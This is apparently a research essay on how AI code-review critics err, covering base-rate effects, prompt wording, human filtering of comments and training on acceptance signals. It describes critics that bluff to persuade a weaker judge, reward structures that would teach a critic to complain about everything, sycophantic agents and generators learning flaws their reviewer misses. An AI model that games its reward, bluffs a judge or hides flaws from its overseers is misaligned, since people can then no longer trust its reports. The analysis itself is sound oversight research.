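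Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. This is good evidence that a belief about frequency can change a model's errors without changing its goal, and with little change in its ability.

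But the size of the shift was usually wrong. An ideal observer would multiply the odds of "AI" by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1. Before assistant training, the models multiplied them by between 1.2 and 4. Afterwards, five of the six multiplied them by at least 39. These figures treat the models' answer probabilities as beliefs, and the trained models gave more extreme probabilities in general. The shift also depended on the wording; for one model, naming the share of human texts first roughly halved it on a logarithmic scale.

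Suppose critic B starts with a 50% prior that a program is flawed, and experimenters tell it that the rate is 10%. Its prior odds of a flaw should fall by a factor of nine. If B shifts twice that far on a logarithmic scale, the odds fall by a factor of 81. An observer who assumes that B used the number correctly will then misestimate the weight B gives to a false alarm by a factor of nine. Before relying on a stated base rate, the observer should therefore measure how much the critic's decisions change when that rate changes.

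Beliefs can affect sensitivity too. Some models in the study had a negative d', meaning they rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A criterion can't cause this, because it affects all texts alike. The models' internal activations distinguished the two groups well, but several models relied on the wrong cues. In short chat messages, for example, they took long words and nouns as evidence of AI authorship, when these features actually indicated human authorship.

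A negative d' would also fit a model that was trying to answer wrongly. Labelled examples help to rule this out, because such a model could use them to become less accurate. With 16 labelled examples in the prompt, sensitivity reliably rose in 8 of 11 tests on chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. Two trained models still scored below chance on the chat messages, but both had improved.

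Laubrock also added about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles to a model's training data. This improved its judgements of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgements of chat messages. Even if every training label is correct, a critic could likewise learn signs of a flaw that are valid in the programs it was trained on but misleading elsewhere. A similar cause could explain why CriticGPT failed to report types of error that contractors rarely planted.

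### How the request changes the errors

The wording of a request can change a critic's errors as much as a different training reward might. Jin and Chen also gave their five models a longer prompt, which asked for a verdict and then, if it was negative, an explanation and a corrected program. The table compares this prompt with one that asked only for the verdict, on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. In their paper, "positive" means that a model judged the code correct, so a false negative is a correct program that the model rejected.

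| Model | Correct programs rejected: verdict only, full request | Buggy programs accepted: verdict only, full request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2%, 73.2% | 2.4%, 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6%, 34.1% | 8.5%, 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2%, 36.0% | 2.4%, 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3%, 84.1% | 17.1%, 6.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 35.9%, 48.8% | 6.7%, 4.9% |

All five models rejected more correct programs, including on the other two benchmarks. On MBPP, a larger set of Python problems, the share of correct programs GPT-4o rejected rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. Asking for an explanation without a fix had mixed effects, and Mistral rejected fewer correct programs. Because the prompt asked for the verdict first, the request itself seems to have made the models stricter, rather than anything they noticed while writing the explanation.

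For Gemini, the published rates give a d' of 2.0 under both prompts, but the criterion falls from −0.36 under one to −0.60 under the other. If the model's prior probability that a program is flawed is one half, the implied ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the gain from a catch falls from 0.49 to 0.30. Someone who had seen only one prompt would have mistaken that prompt's ratio for a fixed property of the model.

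Another possible confound is that the model misunderstood the request. About 14% of the explanations for wrong rejections cited a requirement that was not in the task, and another 12% misread the task. In these cases, the model may have understood the code but reported a hallucinated flaw because it was wrong about what the user wanted.

Hits are ambiguous too. When the models correctly rejected buggy HumanEval programs, their explanations identified the right type of bug only 44–65% of the time, according to GPT-4o, which compared them with the known bugs. Some hits may have been complaints about something other than the actual bug.

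Jin and Chen use a model's proposed fixes to check its rejections. Their filter runs the original program and the fixed version on the same tests. It reverses the rejection if both pass and behave identically, since the fix was then unnecessary, or if the original passes and the fix fails. On HumanEval, this reduced the average rate of wrong rejections from 54.8% to 16.3%, though some models accepted slightly more programs with bugs. The same check could help an observer identify complaints about flaws that don't exist.

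### When the critic or the observer lacks information

A critic may miss a flaw because it has seen too little of the program. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, the strongest of which was GPT-4-turbo, whether Java and Python functions met their descriptions. They examined 15 wrong acceptances by each model. In 37% of these cases, the model had overlooked wrong behaviour. In 32%, it had missed that the function needed another part of the project, and in 27% the description was ambiguous.

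However, the researchers concluded that missing context was not a major factor in the overall error rates, because the results were much the same when they repeated the analysis with only the 138 functions that needed nothing outside the standard library. Missing context can still explain an individual miss.

The observer may also be wrong about which programs are flawed. Crupi and colleagues began with 460 programming problems and found that for 59 of them, the supposedly correct solution failed its own tests. For another nine, an empty function passed. They removed these and other faulty problems, but still found a few cases where a model had rightly rejected a flawed program that passed its tests. In those cases, the model's correct verdict was recorded as an error.

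An incomplete list of known bugs has the same effect. Suppose a critic flags 80 of 100 programs with a known bug and 20 of 100 that the researchers believe are sound. It appears to give equal weight to false alarms and catches. But suppose 12 of the "sound" programs have unlisted bugs, and the critic correctly identifies the bugs in 10 of them. It has then caught 90 of 112 flawed programs and wrongly flagged only 10 of 88 sound ones. Its d' is 2.06 instead of 1.68. If its threshold for flagging accounts for how common flaws are, it behaves as though a false alarm loses 1.8 times as much as a catch gains. The better a critic is at finding new bugs, the more an incomplete list understates its precision.

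### Habits without an objective

Reinforcement learning might leave a critic with no objective at all, only thousands of separate habits, such as commenting on short variable names or ending with a warning. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes a related argument, that a model shaped by a reward need not pursue it.

In familiar cases, a critic with an objective and a critic with a set of habits can produce the same reports. Their reports should differ when the code stays the same but commenting on it has different consequences. If a critic's objective is to save programmers time, it should stop commenting on variable names in a script that its owner will delete tomorrow. It should also find new ways to save time, such as writing a test if it learns that programmers no longer read comments but do look at failing tests. A critic with only habits triggered by the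 code would keep commenting in both cases.

The evidence from language models is mixed. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues raised the penalty for wrong answers, models still answered nearly every question, which looks like habit. Laubrock's models responded to a stated fact about the world, but by the wrong amount. The last-turn reversals in the debate experiment by Wells and colleagues look strategic but could also be habit, because training had rewarded that exact sequence. Behaviour that seems clever is weak evidence of an objective unless it appears in a situation training did not cover.

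A critic could also fall somewhere in between, for example by weighing consequences for possible security holes but commenting on style by habit. An observer should therefore test different kinds of flaw separately.

### Five tests and what each hypothesis predicts

The table below compares four hypotheses about a critic. Its predictions are based on the arguments and experiments so far, not on a study that ran all five tests.

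| Test | Its goal is to report real, serious flaws | Its goal is to report flaws like those in training | Its goal is to convince the judge | It has only habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched programs: sound, flawed, and harmlessly edited | Reports the flawed version | Also reports harmless edits that resemble training flaws | Complains about all three if a complaint is likely to succeed | Reports whatever looks like a trained case |
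| A rare type of flaw becomes common, and the critic knows it | Reports it more often | Little change | Reports it more often if the judge recognises it | Little change |
| The same flaw does more or less harm | Reports it on weaker evidence when the harm is greater | Little change | Follows how alarming the flaw sounds | Little change |
| The stated cost of a false alarm rises | Reports fewer doubtful flaws | Little change | Changes only if the judge applies the new cost | Little change |
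| The judge becomes able to check claims | Reports more doubtful flaws, because checking is cheap | Little change | Makes fewer false claims | Little change until further training |

Crupi and colleagues ran a version of the first test. They took 332 correct functions that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had accepted and made two variants of each, one with a planted bug and one with a harmless change, such as a renamed variable or a `for` loop rewritten as a `while` loop. GPT-4 rejected at least 88% of the buggy variants, but also 21% of the harmless Java variants and 36% of the harmless Python ones. Testing only the buggy variants would have missed these false rejections and made GPT-4 seem an excellent critic.

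The model might have rejected the harmless variants because they looked odd, but the selection of functions could also explain some of the rejections. An inconsistent model will reject some functions on a second reading that it accepted on the first, even if nothing has changed. A better test would therefore also have the model reread the unedited function. The harmless edits should also resemble the planted bugs as closely as possible, for example by replacing `x < 10` with `x <= 9` where x is a whole number.

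The second test distinguishes a preference for familiar flaws from outdated expectations. In an earlier example, a suspicious line raised the probability of a rare bug to 17%, too low to report at a threshold of 4/13. If the experimenters tell the critic that this type of bug is now ten times as common, the same line should raise the probability to 71%, and a critic with the intended objective should report it. A critic that still doesn't report it may prefer familiar flaws, or it may have ignored the new frequency. To check whether the critic uses the frequencies it is given, the experimenters could also say that a common type has become rare and see whether reports of that type fall.

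Severity usually varies with ease of detection, since a bug that crashes a program is both serious and easy to notice. Experimenters can separate the two by putting the same function in two projects. A rounding error might waste 10 minutes in a game's score table and the equivalent of 40 minutes in a billing system. With the same V and F as before, the reporting threshold is 31% for the game and 9% for the billing system. A critic that considers the flaw 20% likely should report it only in the billing system. The experimenters would have to state that both projects were tested equally thoroughly, so the critic has no reason to expect fewer bugs in one of them.

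Changing the stated penalties for false alarms and missed flaws is the simplest test to run but one of the hardest to interpret. If the critic's reports don't change, it may be following habits alone, or it may be unable to turn a penalty into a threshold for reporting. To check, experimenters can give it the probability of a flaw and both penalties, then ask whether a comment would be worthwhile. If it answers correctly but its reviews stay the same, inability is a less likely explanation. If its reports do change, the test shows that it follows instructions about penalties, but it could still weigh the two errors in almost any way when no penalties are stated.

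The last test is useful because two hypotheses predict opposite changes in the number of false alarms. When a reader can check claims easily, a critic with the intended objective should report more suspected flaws, including many that turn out to be wrong. A critic whose objective is to persuade should bluff less, because the reader will catch it. DeepMind's critic relied on bluffs when its judge was weaker, but it had trained against that judge. With a finished critic, the experimenters have to describe the new judge in the prompt, and the description may not change what the critic reports. If so, they can continue training copies of the critic with different judges, but this would test what each copy learns rather than what the original had learned.

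Small samples can hide these differences. To detect a rise in reports from 20% to 30% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 290 programs in each condition. Showing the critic the same programs in both conditions usually reduces this number.

### Reconstructing a reward from behaviour

Other researchers have tried to recover a whole reward function instead of testing a few hypotheses. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. They assume that training found the best balance between earning reward and staying close to the original model. If so, the reward for an answer is, apart from a constant for each prompt,

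β × log(probability after training / probability before training),

where β is the strength of the pull towards the original model. Suppose that training raises the probability that a critic reports a certain flaw from 5% to 20%, so the probability that it stays silent falls from 95% to 80%. Then reporting must have earned β × [log(20/5) − log(80/95)], or about 1.56β, more than silence.

Because a response can be any text, the researchers estimate the reward indirectly. They show a second network one response from the trained model and four from the original, and train it to score the trained model's response highest. They use these scores as the reconstructed reward.

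The researchers tested the method on five known reward models for chat. The reconstructed and true rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, and ranked pairs of answers in the same order in 84–88% of cases. When the researchers trained the original model again with a reconstructed reward, GPT-4 preferred the result to the first trained model in 46–49% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected if both were equally good.

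This success doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the method assumes a particular planner and a known starting point. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that several rewards can lead to the same behaviour, and aim only to find one that explains the change. The assumption that training found the best balance can be badly wrong. In *Honesty Is a Race*, one reward favoured reporting bugs, but after 30 steps of training the critic had stopped reporting them. Reconstructing the reward at that point would suggest that the reward punished bug reports.

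*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a short list of possible goals. In its task, which resembles criticism, someone has baked a cake or written a poem and asks a speaker for an opinion. The language model is given the speaker's rating, from one to five stars, and chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both informative and kind often call a one-star cake "not amazing".

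The researchers explain these choices with a model from psychology. The value of a remark is

(weight × information) + (weight × kindness) + (weight × self-presentation),

where self-presentation means appearing to have a certain balance of honesty and kindness. Remarks with a higher value are more likely, but the speaker doesn't always choose the best one. This assumption about the planner makes it possible to estimate the three weights from the choices.

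When the researchers told language models to be informative or to make someone feel good, the estimated weights usually changed as expected. The researchers also tracked two open models during training on human or AI preferences. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the original model seemed to matter more than the preference data or the training algorithm. If this is also true of critics, some of what looks like a learned objective may predate their training to find flaws.

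Beigi and colleagues studied chat answers, and Murthy and colleagues studied polite opinions, so neither experiment shows how well these methods work on models trained to find flaws. Researchers could adapt Murthy and colleagues' method by replacing kindness with goals such as appearing thorough or winning the judge's agreement. But the method can only estimate weights for the goals researchers include. If a critic pursued an unlisted goal, the method would attribute its behaviour to the listed goals or treat it as noise. Researchers could detect this only if the fitted weights failed to predict new reports.

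## What a person and a critic produce together

A critic's errors usually do harm only if the person who reads the critique fails to catch them. That person dismisses some comments, acts on others and may notice flaws that the critic missed. The errors in the finished work therefore differ from the critic's own.

### The person as a filter

Suppose a set of programs contains 100 real flaws. The critic reports 60 of them, along with 40 flaws that don't exist. A programmer checks every comment and keeps 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. The programmer also finds 4 of the 40 flaws that the critic missed. With these invented numbers, the results are:

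| | Critic alone | Critic and programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws reported | 60 | 54 + 4 = 58 |
| False reports | 40 | 12 |
| Real flaws that escape | 40 | 6 + 36 = 42 |
| Precision | 60% | 83% |
| Recall | 60% | 58% |

Precision rises sharply, but recall falls slightly because the programmer dismisses six correct comments and finds only four flaws that the critic missed. Of the 42 flaws that are still missed, 36 never appeared in the critique.

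A programmer can remove a critic's false alarms more easily than find the flaws it missed, because each comment shows where to look and what to test. In the ten-line sensor function, a single run is enough to refute the warning about division by zero, but nothing in the critique points to the bug on line 7, so the programmer has to suspect it before testing for it. The programmer can also finish checking a comment but could search for unreported flaws indefinitely.

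If the critic's recall is r, the programmer keeps a share k of the true comments and finds a share f of the missed flaws, then

recall of the pair = rk + (1 − r)f.

This is higher than the critic's own recall only if f is above r(1 − k)/(1 − r), which is 15% in the example.

The pattern reverses if false comments are hard to refute. A programmer who kept 95% of the false comments, instead of 30%, would remove only two of them but restore four missed flaws. This could happen if the critic has learned to persuade, or if the comments are about a library the programmer doesn't know.

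The value of f may depend on the critique. Suppose the programmer finds 40% of all flaws without help. If the flaws the critic missed are no harder to find than the others, and the programmer searches for them just as thoroughly after reading the critique, the programmer should find 16 of them, bringing the pair's total to 70. Finding only four would mean the critique had drawn the programmer's attention away from the rest of the code.

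### What contractors did with CriticGPT's comments

McAleese and colleagues tested human-critic teams by giving contractors a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them. They less often reworded comments or added their own, so they mainly filtered CriticGPT's output.

Critiques by teams of a contractor and CriticGPT resembled CriticGPT's own. On natural bugs, the teams' critiques contained hallucinated flaws and nitpicks less often than CriticGPT's, though more often than those of contractors working alone. The teams' critiques were much more comprehensive than lone contractors', but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to a lone contractor's in 60.4% of comparisons, about the same as the 62.8% for CriticGPT alone.

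Deleting comments at random, or lowering the bonus that CriticGPT's search gives to longer critiques, would also make a critique less likely to contain a false comment. But the teams of contractors and CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone did at any equally comprehensive setting, so the contractors must have been able to tell true comments from false ones to some extent. The experiment may overstate this ability, because the raters came from the same pool of contractors, and a false comment that convinced the contractor on a team could also have convinced the rater.

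Critics did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to difficult competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a program that passed the tests and one that failed, using a critique of each but without running any code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to obtain a correct solution but gave the critic only one attempt. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure. It couldn't find the bugs, so the contractors had little useful information to filter.

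The critic helped more with the ChatGPT answers rated flawless, where second readers found serious problems in 24% of cases with a critique and 6% without. However, the 24% applies only to answers the critic objected to. If it objected to half of all answers, its critiques led readers to serious problems in 12% of the total, twice the unaided rate. If it objected to a quarter, the figure is 6%, the same as the unaided rate. Even then, readers with critiques would have found as many problems as unaided readers while reading only a quarter as many answers.

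### How a critique directs attention

The best test of whether a critique narrows a reader's search is an experiment with 29 developers. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted problems in short Python and Java programs, avoiding very obvious ones. The developers reviewed some programs without help, some starting from a review by GPT-4, and some starting from a review that identified every planted problem. The researchers wrote this last kind of review themselves but told the developers it was automatic.

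| | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the review provided | – | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted problems in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that developers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Without help, the developers found half of the issues. If they had kept everything GPT-4 found and discovered half of the rest, they would have found about 71%, but they found only 50%. Developers who started from GPT-4's review mostly commented on the lines it had mentioned, and they kept 89% of its comments on average. Their final reviews contained more issues than unaided ones (11.8 against 7.7), but the extra ones tended to be minor. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and the developers were about equally confident in all three conditions.

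The problems that GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people, which could explain part of the shortfall. The experiment was also small. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a planted problem was almost exactly zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from halving the odds to doubling them. The study is two years old, though *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites it as evidence against trusting AI reviews too much.

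Developers given the complete review reported nearly all the planted problems, so they did not need to search well when the critic had missed nothing. But every comment in that review was true, so this result can't show how well they would have rejected false comments.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers the automatic review only after they have written their own. This would probably not save any time, but in the filter model it could raise f from 10% to the unaided 40%, and the total from 58 flaws to 70.

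### Evidence on over-reliance

Automation bias is a tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Either could make a person keep the critic's false comments or stop looking for flaws too soon.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult two-option questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants answered, discussed the question with an older OpenAI model and could then change their answer. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and its initial answers were right three times out of four.

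The discussion raised participants' accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's initial answer every time would have given 75%. Participants had some ability to tell when the model was wrong. Measured in log-odds, they moved only about half as far towards its answer when it was wrong as when it was right.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the discussion. They moved less towards its answer and were more accurate when it was wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. The arguments seem to have made people more sceptical without making them much better at recognising errors. In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

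Recchia and colleagues also describe a 2024 review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, although the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall difference. Together they did better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In the filter model, a person who dismisses many true comments and finds few new flaws can also make a strong critic's results worse.

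The evidence on code is mixed. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, 12 participants (37.5%) looked for different things when a label attributed the code to AI. Some trusted that code more and focused on its style, while others trusted it less and looked for logic errors. The label concerned the code's author, not its critic, but a warning about AI could affect how people read critiques in similarly varied ways. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes the wider literature on reviewing AI-written code as fragmented and contradictory.

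A critique that reports nothing may be the riskiest kind, because the person has no comments to check and must find any flaws alone. One developer surveyed for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already reported everything. In a talk on OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues reported that some people already relied on its approval as proof that code was safe.

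Some critics even praise a flaw. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) describes an instruction file for coding agents that referred to a directory that did not exist. A human reviewer flagged the error, but the AI reviewer listed the folder structure as one of the file's strengths. Such praise could mislead a reader more than silence would, because it discourages them from checking the part that contains the error.

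OpenAI's experience suggests that its reviewer helps overall. Trębacz and colleagues write that merged changes now need bug fixes less often, though they give no figures. Better code from programmers or their tools could also have contributed to the decline. The rate of bug fixes is still more relevant evidence than a count of comments, because it reflects some of the flaws that both the critic and the person missed.

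### Why acting on a comment doesn't prove it right

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Trębacz and colleagues report that, overall, 52.7% of its comments led OpenAI's own programmers to change their code. The rate was 53% for pull requests written by people and 46% for those written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer commented on 36% of the Codex pull requests.

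The share of comments that lead to changes depends on the programmers as well as the critic. If the critic's precision is π, and programmers act on a share a of true comments and a share b of false ones, then

share acted on = πa + (1 − π)b.

Very different critics could therefore have produced the 52.7%.

| True comments acted on | False comments acted on | Precision that gives 52.7% |
|---|---|---|
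| 90% | 30% | 38% |
| 90% | 10% | 53% |
| 60% | 0% | 88% |

The gap between 46% and 53% is just as ambiguous. The reviewer may be less accurate on Codex's code, or the people responsible for that code may know it less well and take comments on it less seriously.

Coding agents often helped with the changes at OpenAI, which makes b harder to estimate because these agents tend to accept criticism too readily. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents edited their code after 56–80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. Having agents record which claims they had tested before replying reduced this to 23–50%. But when simply told to stand firm, an agent ignored more than half of the valid bug reports on unfinished code.

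People also dismiss correct comments. In the talk, Maja Trębacz described several times when a comment on her own code seemed wrong, but she found after an hour's investigation that it was right. With less time, she would have dismissed it.

Field studies show how much the measured success of AI code reviewers depends on how success is defined. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted a comment as successful if someone had marked its discussion thread as resolved on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a popular reviewing tool. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) checked whether merged code had moved closer to the reviewer's suggested code.

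| Study | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Thread marked as resolved | 73% for Copilot, 67% for Cursor, 55% for Codex |
| Lin and colleagues | Developer accepted the comment, among comments with replies | 36% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Merged code resembles the suggestion | 17% for AI reviewers, 57% for people |

The studies covered different tools and projects, so the definitions don't explain all of the variation. Each measure also misclassifies some comments. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers had accepted the comment in 114 of 470 discussions that nobody had marked as resolved. Lin and colleagues could classify only comments with replies, fewer than a tenth of the total, and developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree. Of the 383 unadopted suggestions that Zhong and colleagues examined, 28.7% contained incorrect code. For another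 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem a different way, so a critic could be right about a flaw even though its suggestion counts as a failure.

A changed line doesn't show that the flaw is gone. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity that isn't positive. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The programmer adds a check that rejects negative numbers but still allows zero, which fixes the reviewer's example but only part of the flaw. A later revision rejects zero as well, and another one breaks the function again.

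Alenezi simulated such histories for 441 flaws in small Python programs. A rule that treated a flaw as resolved once the commented lines had changed was wrong in nearly three quarters of the cases where the flaw was still present. Alenezi built the histories to include partial repairs and relapses, so this figure is not an estimate of how often the rule fails in real projects.

Even adopted suggestions may not improve the code. In the data from Zhong and colleagues, suggestions from AI reviewers made code slightly longer and more complex on average, whereas those from people made it slightly less complex. Longer code can be better, for example when it adds a missing check, but a count of adopted suggestions doesn't distinguish useful checks from pointless ones.

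### What a critic would learn from accepted comments

Developers of critics already use these signals. Augment Code tunes its reviewer's tools and prompts using data on which comments programmers address, according to *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on real world PRs*. Trębacz and colleagues see reactions and code changes as possible extra training signals. They have good reason, because even the experienced engineers they hired found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. A project's own programmers know more about what the code is supposed to do.

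To see what the signal would teach, suppose a critic earns 1 for each comment that leads to a change, loses 1 for each comment that doesn't, and gets nothing for silence. A comment with probability p of being right earns a positive reward on average when

pa + (1 − p)b > 1/2.

For the programmer in the filter model, a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, so the critic should report any suspected flaw that is more than one-third likely to be real. Suppose instead that a coding agent receives the comments and edits the code after 56% of the false ones, the lowest rate among standard agents in the experiment on mistaken complaints. A comment that is certainly false then earns 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12 on average, so the critic should complain about everything if the agent acts on true comments at least as often.

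This reward also ignores severity. Correcting a spelling mistake gets the same reward as preventing a system failure, whereas OpenAI's formula for the value of a finding includes the cost saved. Nobody can accept or dismiss a comment the critic never made, so a missed flaw gets the same reward as correct silence. In the filter model, feedback would therefore give no information about the 36 escaped flaws that both the critic and the programmer missed.

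The field studies suggest what else such a critic might learn. Cynthia and colleagues found that the best predictor of a comment being resolved was whether it included code the programmer could apply directly, and that long comments were less likely to be resolved. The critic could write clearer comments that are easier to check, which would be useful, but it could also favour flaws with a one-line fix over design problems that take a page to explain.

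In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), newcomers to a project addressed 16% of comments, compared with 3.3% for the most experienced contributors. A critic trained on whether its comments were accepted might learn to criticise newcomers more, if it could tell who wrote the code. This would be reasonable if newcomers' code had more flaws, but not if they were only more willing to accept bad advice. These figures are only correlations, and none of the studies trained a critic on acceptance to see what it learned.

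Another option is to leave the critic unchanged and filter out comments that developers are likely to reject. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict rejection and achieved an F1 score of up to 76%. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments in the data, so if the score refers to rejected comments, predicting rejection every time would already give an F1 score of 72%. Some rejections reflected a team's habits or preferences rather than false claims, and a filter would learn to suppress those comments too.

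The feedback is also sparse. The data for *HalluJudge* (2026) came from a reviewer at the software company Atlassian, where developers reacted to only 557 of 2,000 comments. If people react mainly when a comment is obviously good or bad, the critic gets little guidance on doubtful cases, which reveal the most about its reporting threshold.

### Separate critics for training and for review

Developers can also use a critic to score a generator's code during training. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this critic should be separate from the one that reviews people's work. More false alarms are acceptable from a training critic. It can also use extra information about the task to check whether code follows exact instructions, whereas a reviewer often has to infer what the programmer intended from incomplete evidence.

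Using one critic for both jobs also creates a problem that better accuracy alone might not solve. A generator trained to satisfy a critic learns to avoid the flaws the critic catches, so the remaining flaws are increasingly those the critic misses.

Suppose a generator writes 100 programs, of which 20 crash on empty input, 20 mishandle time zones and 60 are sound. The critic catches 90% of the crashes and 30% of the time-zone errors, so its recall is 60%. It raises no false alarms. As a simple stand-in for reinforcement learning, the developers train the generator to write programs like those the critic approves.

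| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that crash | 20 | 2 |
| Programs that mishandle time zones | 20 | 14 |
| Sound programs | 60 | 60 |
| Share of programs with a flaw | 40% | 21% |
| Same critic's recall | 60% | 38% |

The generator has improved, but the same critic now catches only 38% of its flaws. A different critic that caught 60% of each kind of flaw would still catch 60%. The first critic's approval would therefore be less reassuring than its original recall suggests. This can happen without the generator intending to deceive anyone. In debate training, the critic learns alongside the generator, which may slow this decline in recall.

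False alarms instead push the generator towards unnecessary code. Suppose the critic wrongly objects to 30% of correct programs that divide by a count without an extra guard, but to only 5% of those that have one. The guard is unnecessary, but adding it raises the chance of approval from 70% to 95%, so the generator learns to add it everywhere. Trębacz and colleagues warn of such overly cautious or stylised code, and an over-sensitive training critic could make the problem worse.

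OpenAI's separation of the generator from the deployed reviewer is incomplete, because both are the same underlying model performing different tasks. They may share blind spots, or the model may learn to write flawed code that its own reviews don't catch. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer raises useful issues in code written by Codex and in code written by people. They judge it similarly effective on both.

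But the 46% and 53% count only comments the reviewer made. If Codex learned to write flaws the reviewer couldn't detect, they would affect neither figure. Trębacz and colleagues also tested recall on serious issues an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The newer reviewer found more of the known issues in human-written code than in Codex's, and its recall fell faster on Codex's code when it had less computing time. This could be an early sign that the generator's remaining flaws are harder for the reviewer to catch. It could also mean that Codex makes fewer easy mistakes. The test can't show which explanation is right because it leaves out any flaw the earlier reviewer missed.

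People could find some of those flaws by reviewing a random sample of approved changes without seeing the critique. Comparing their findings with those of people who saw it would also measure how much the critique narrows a reader's search.
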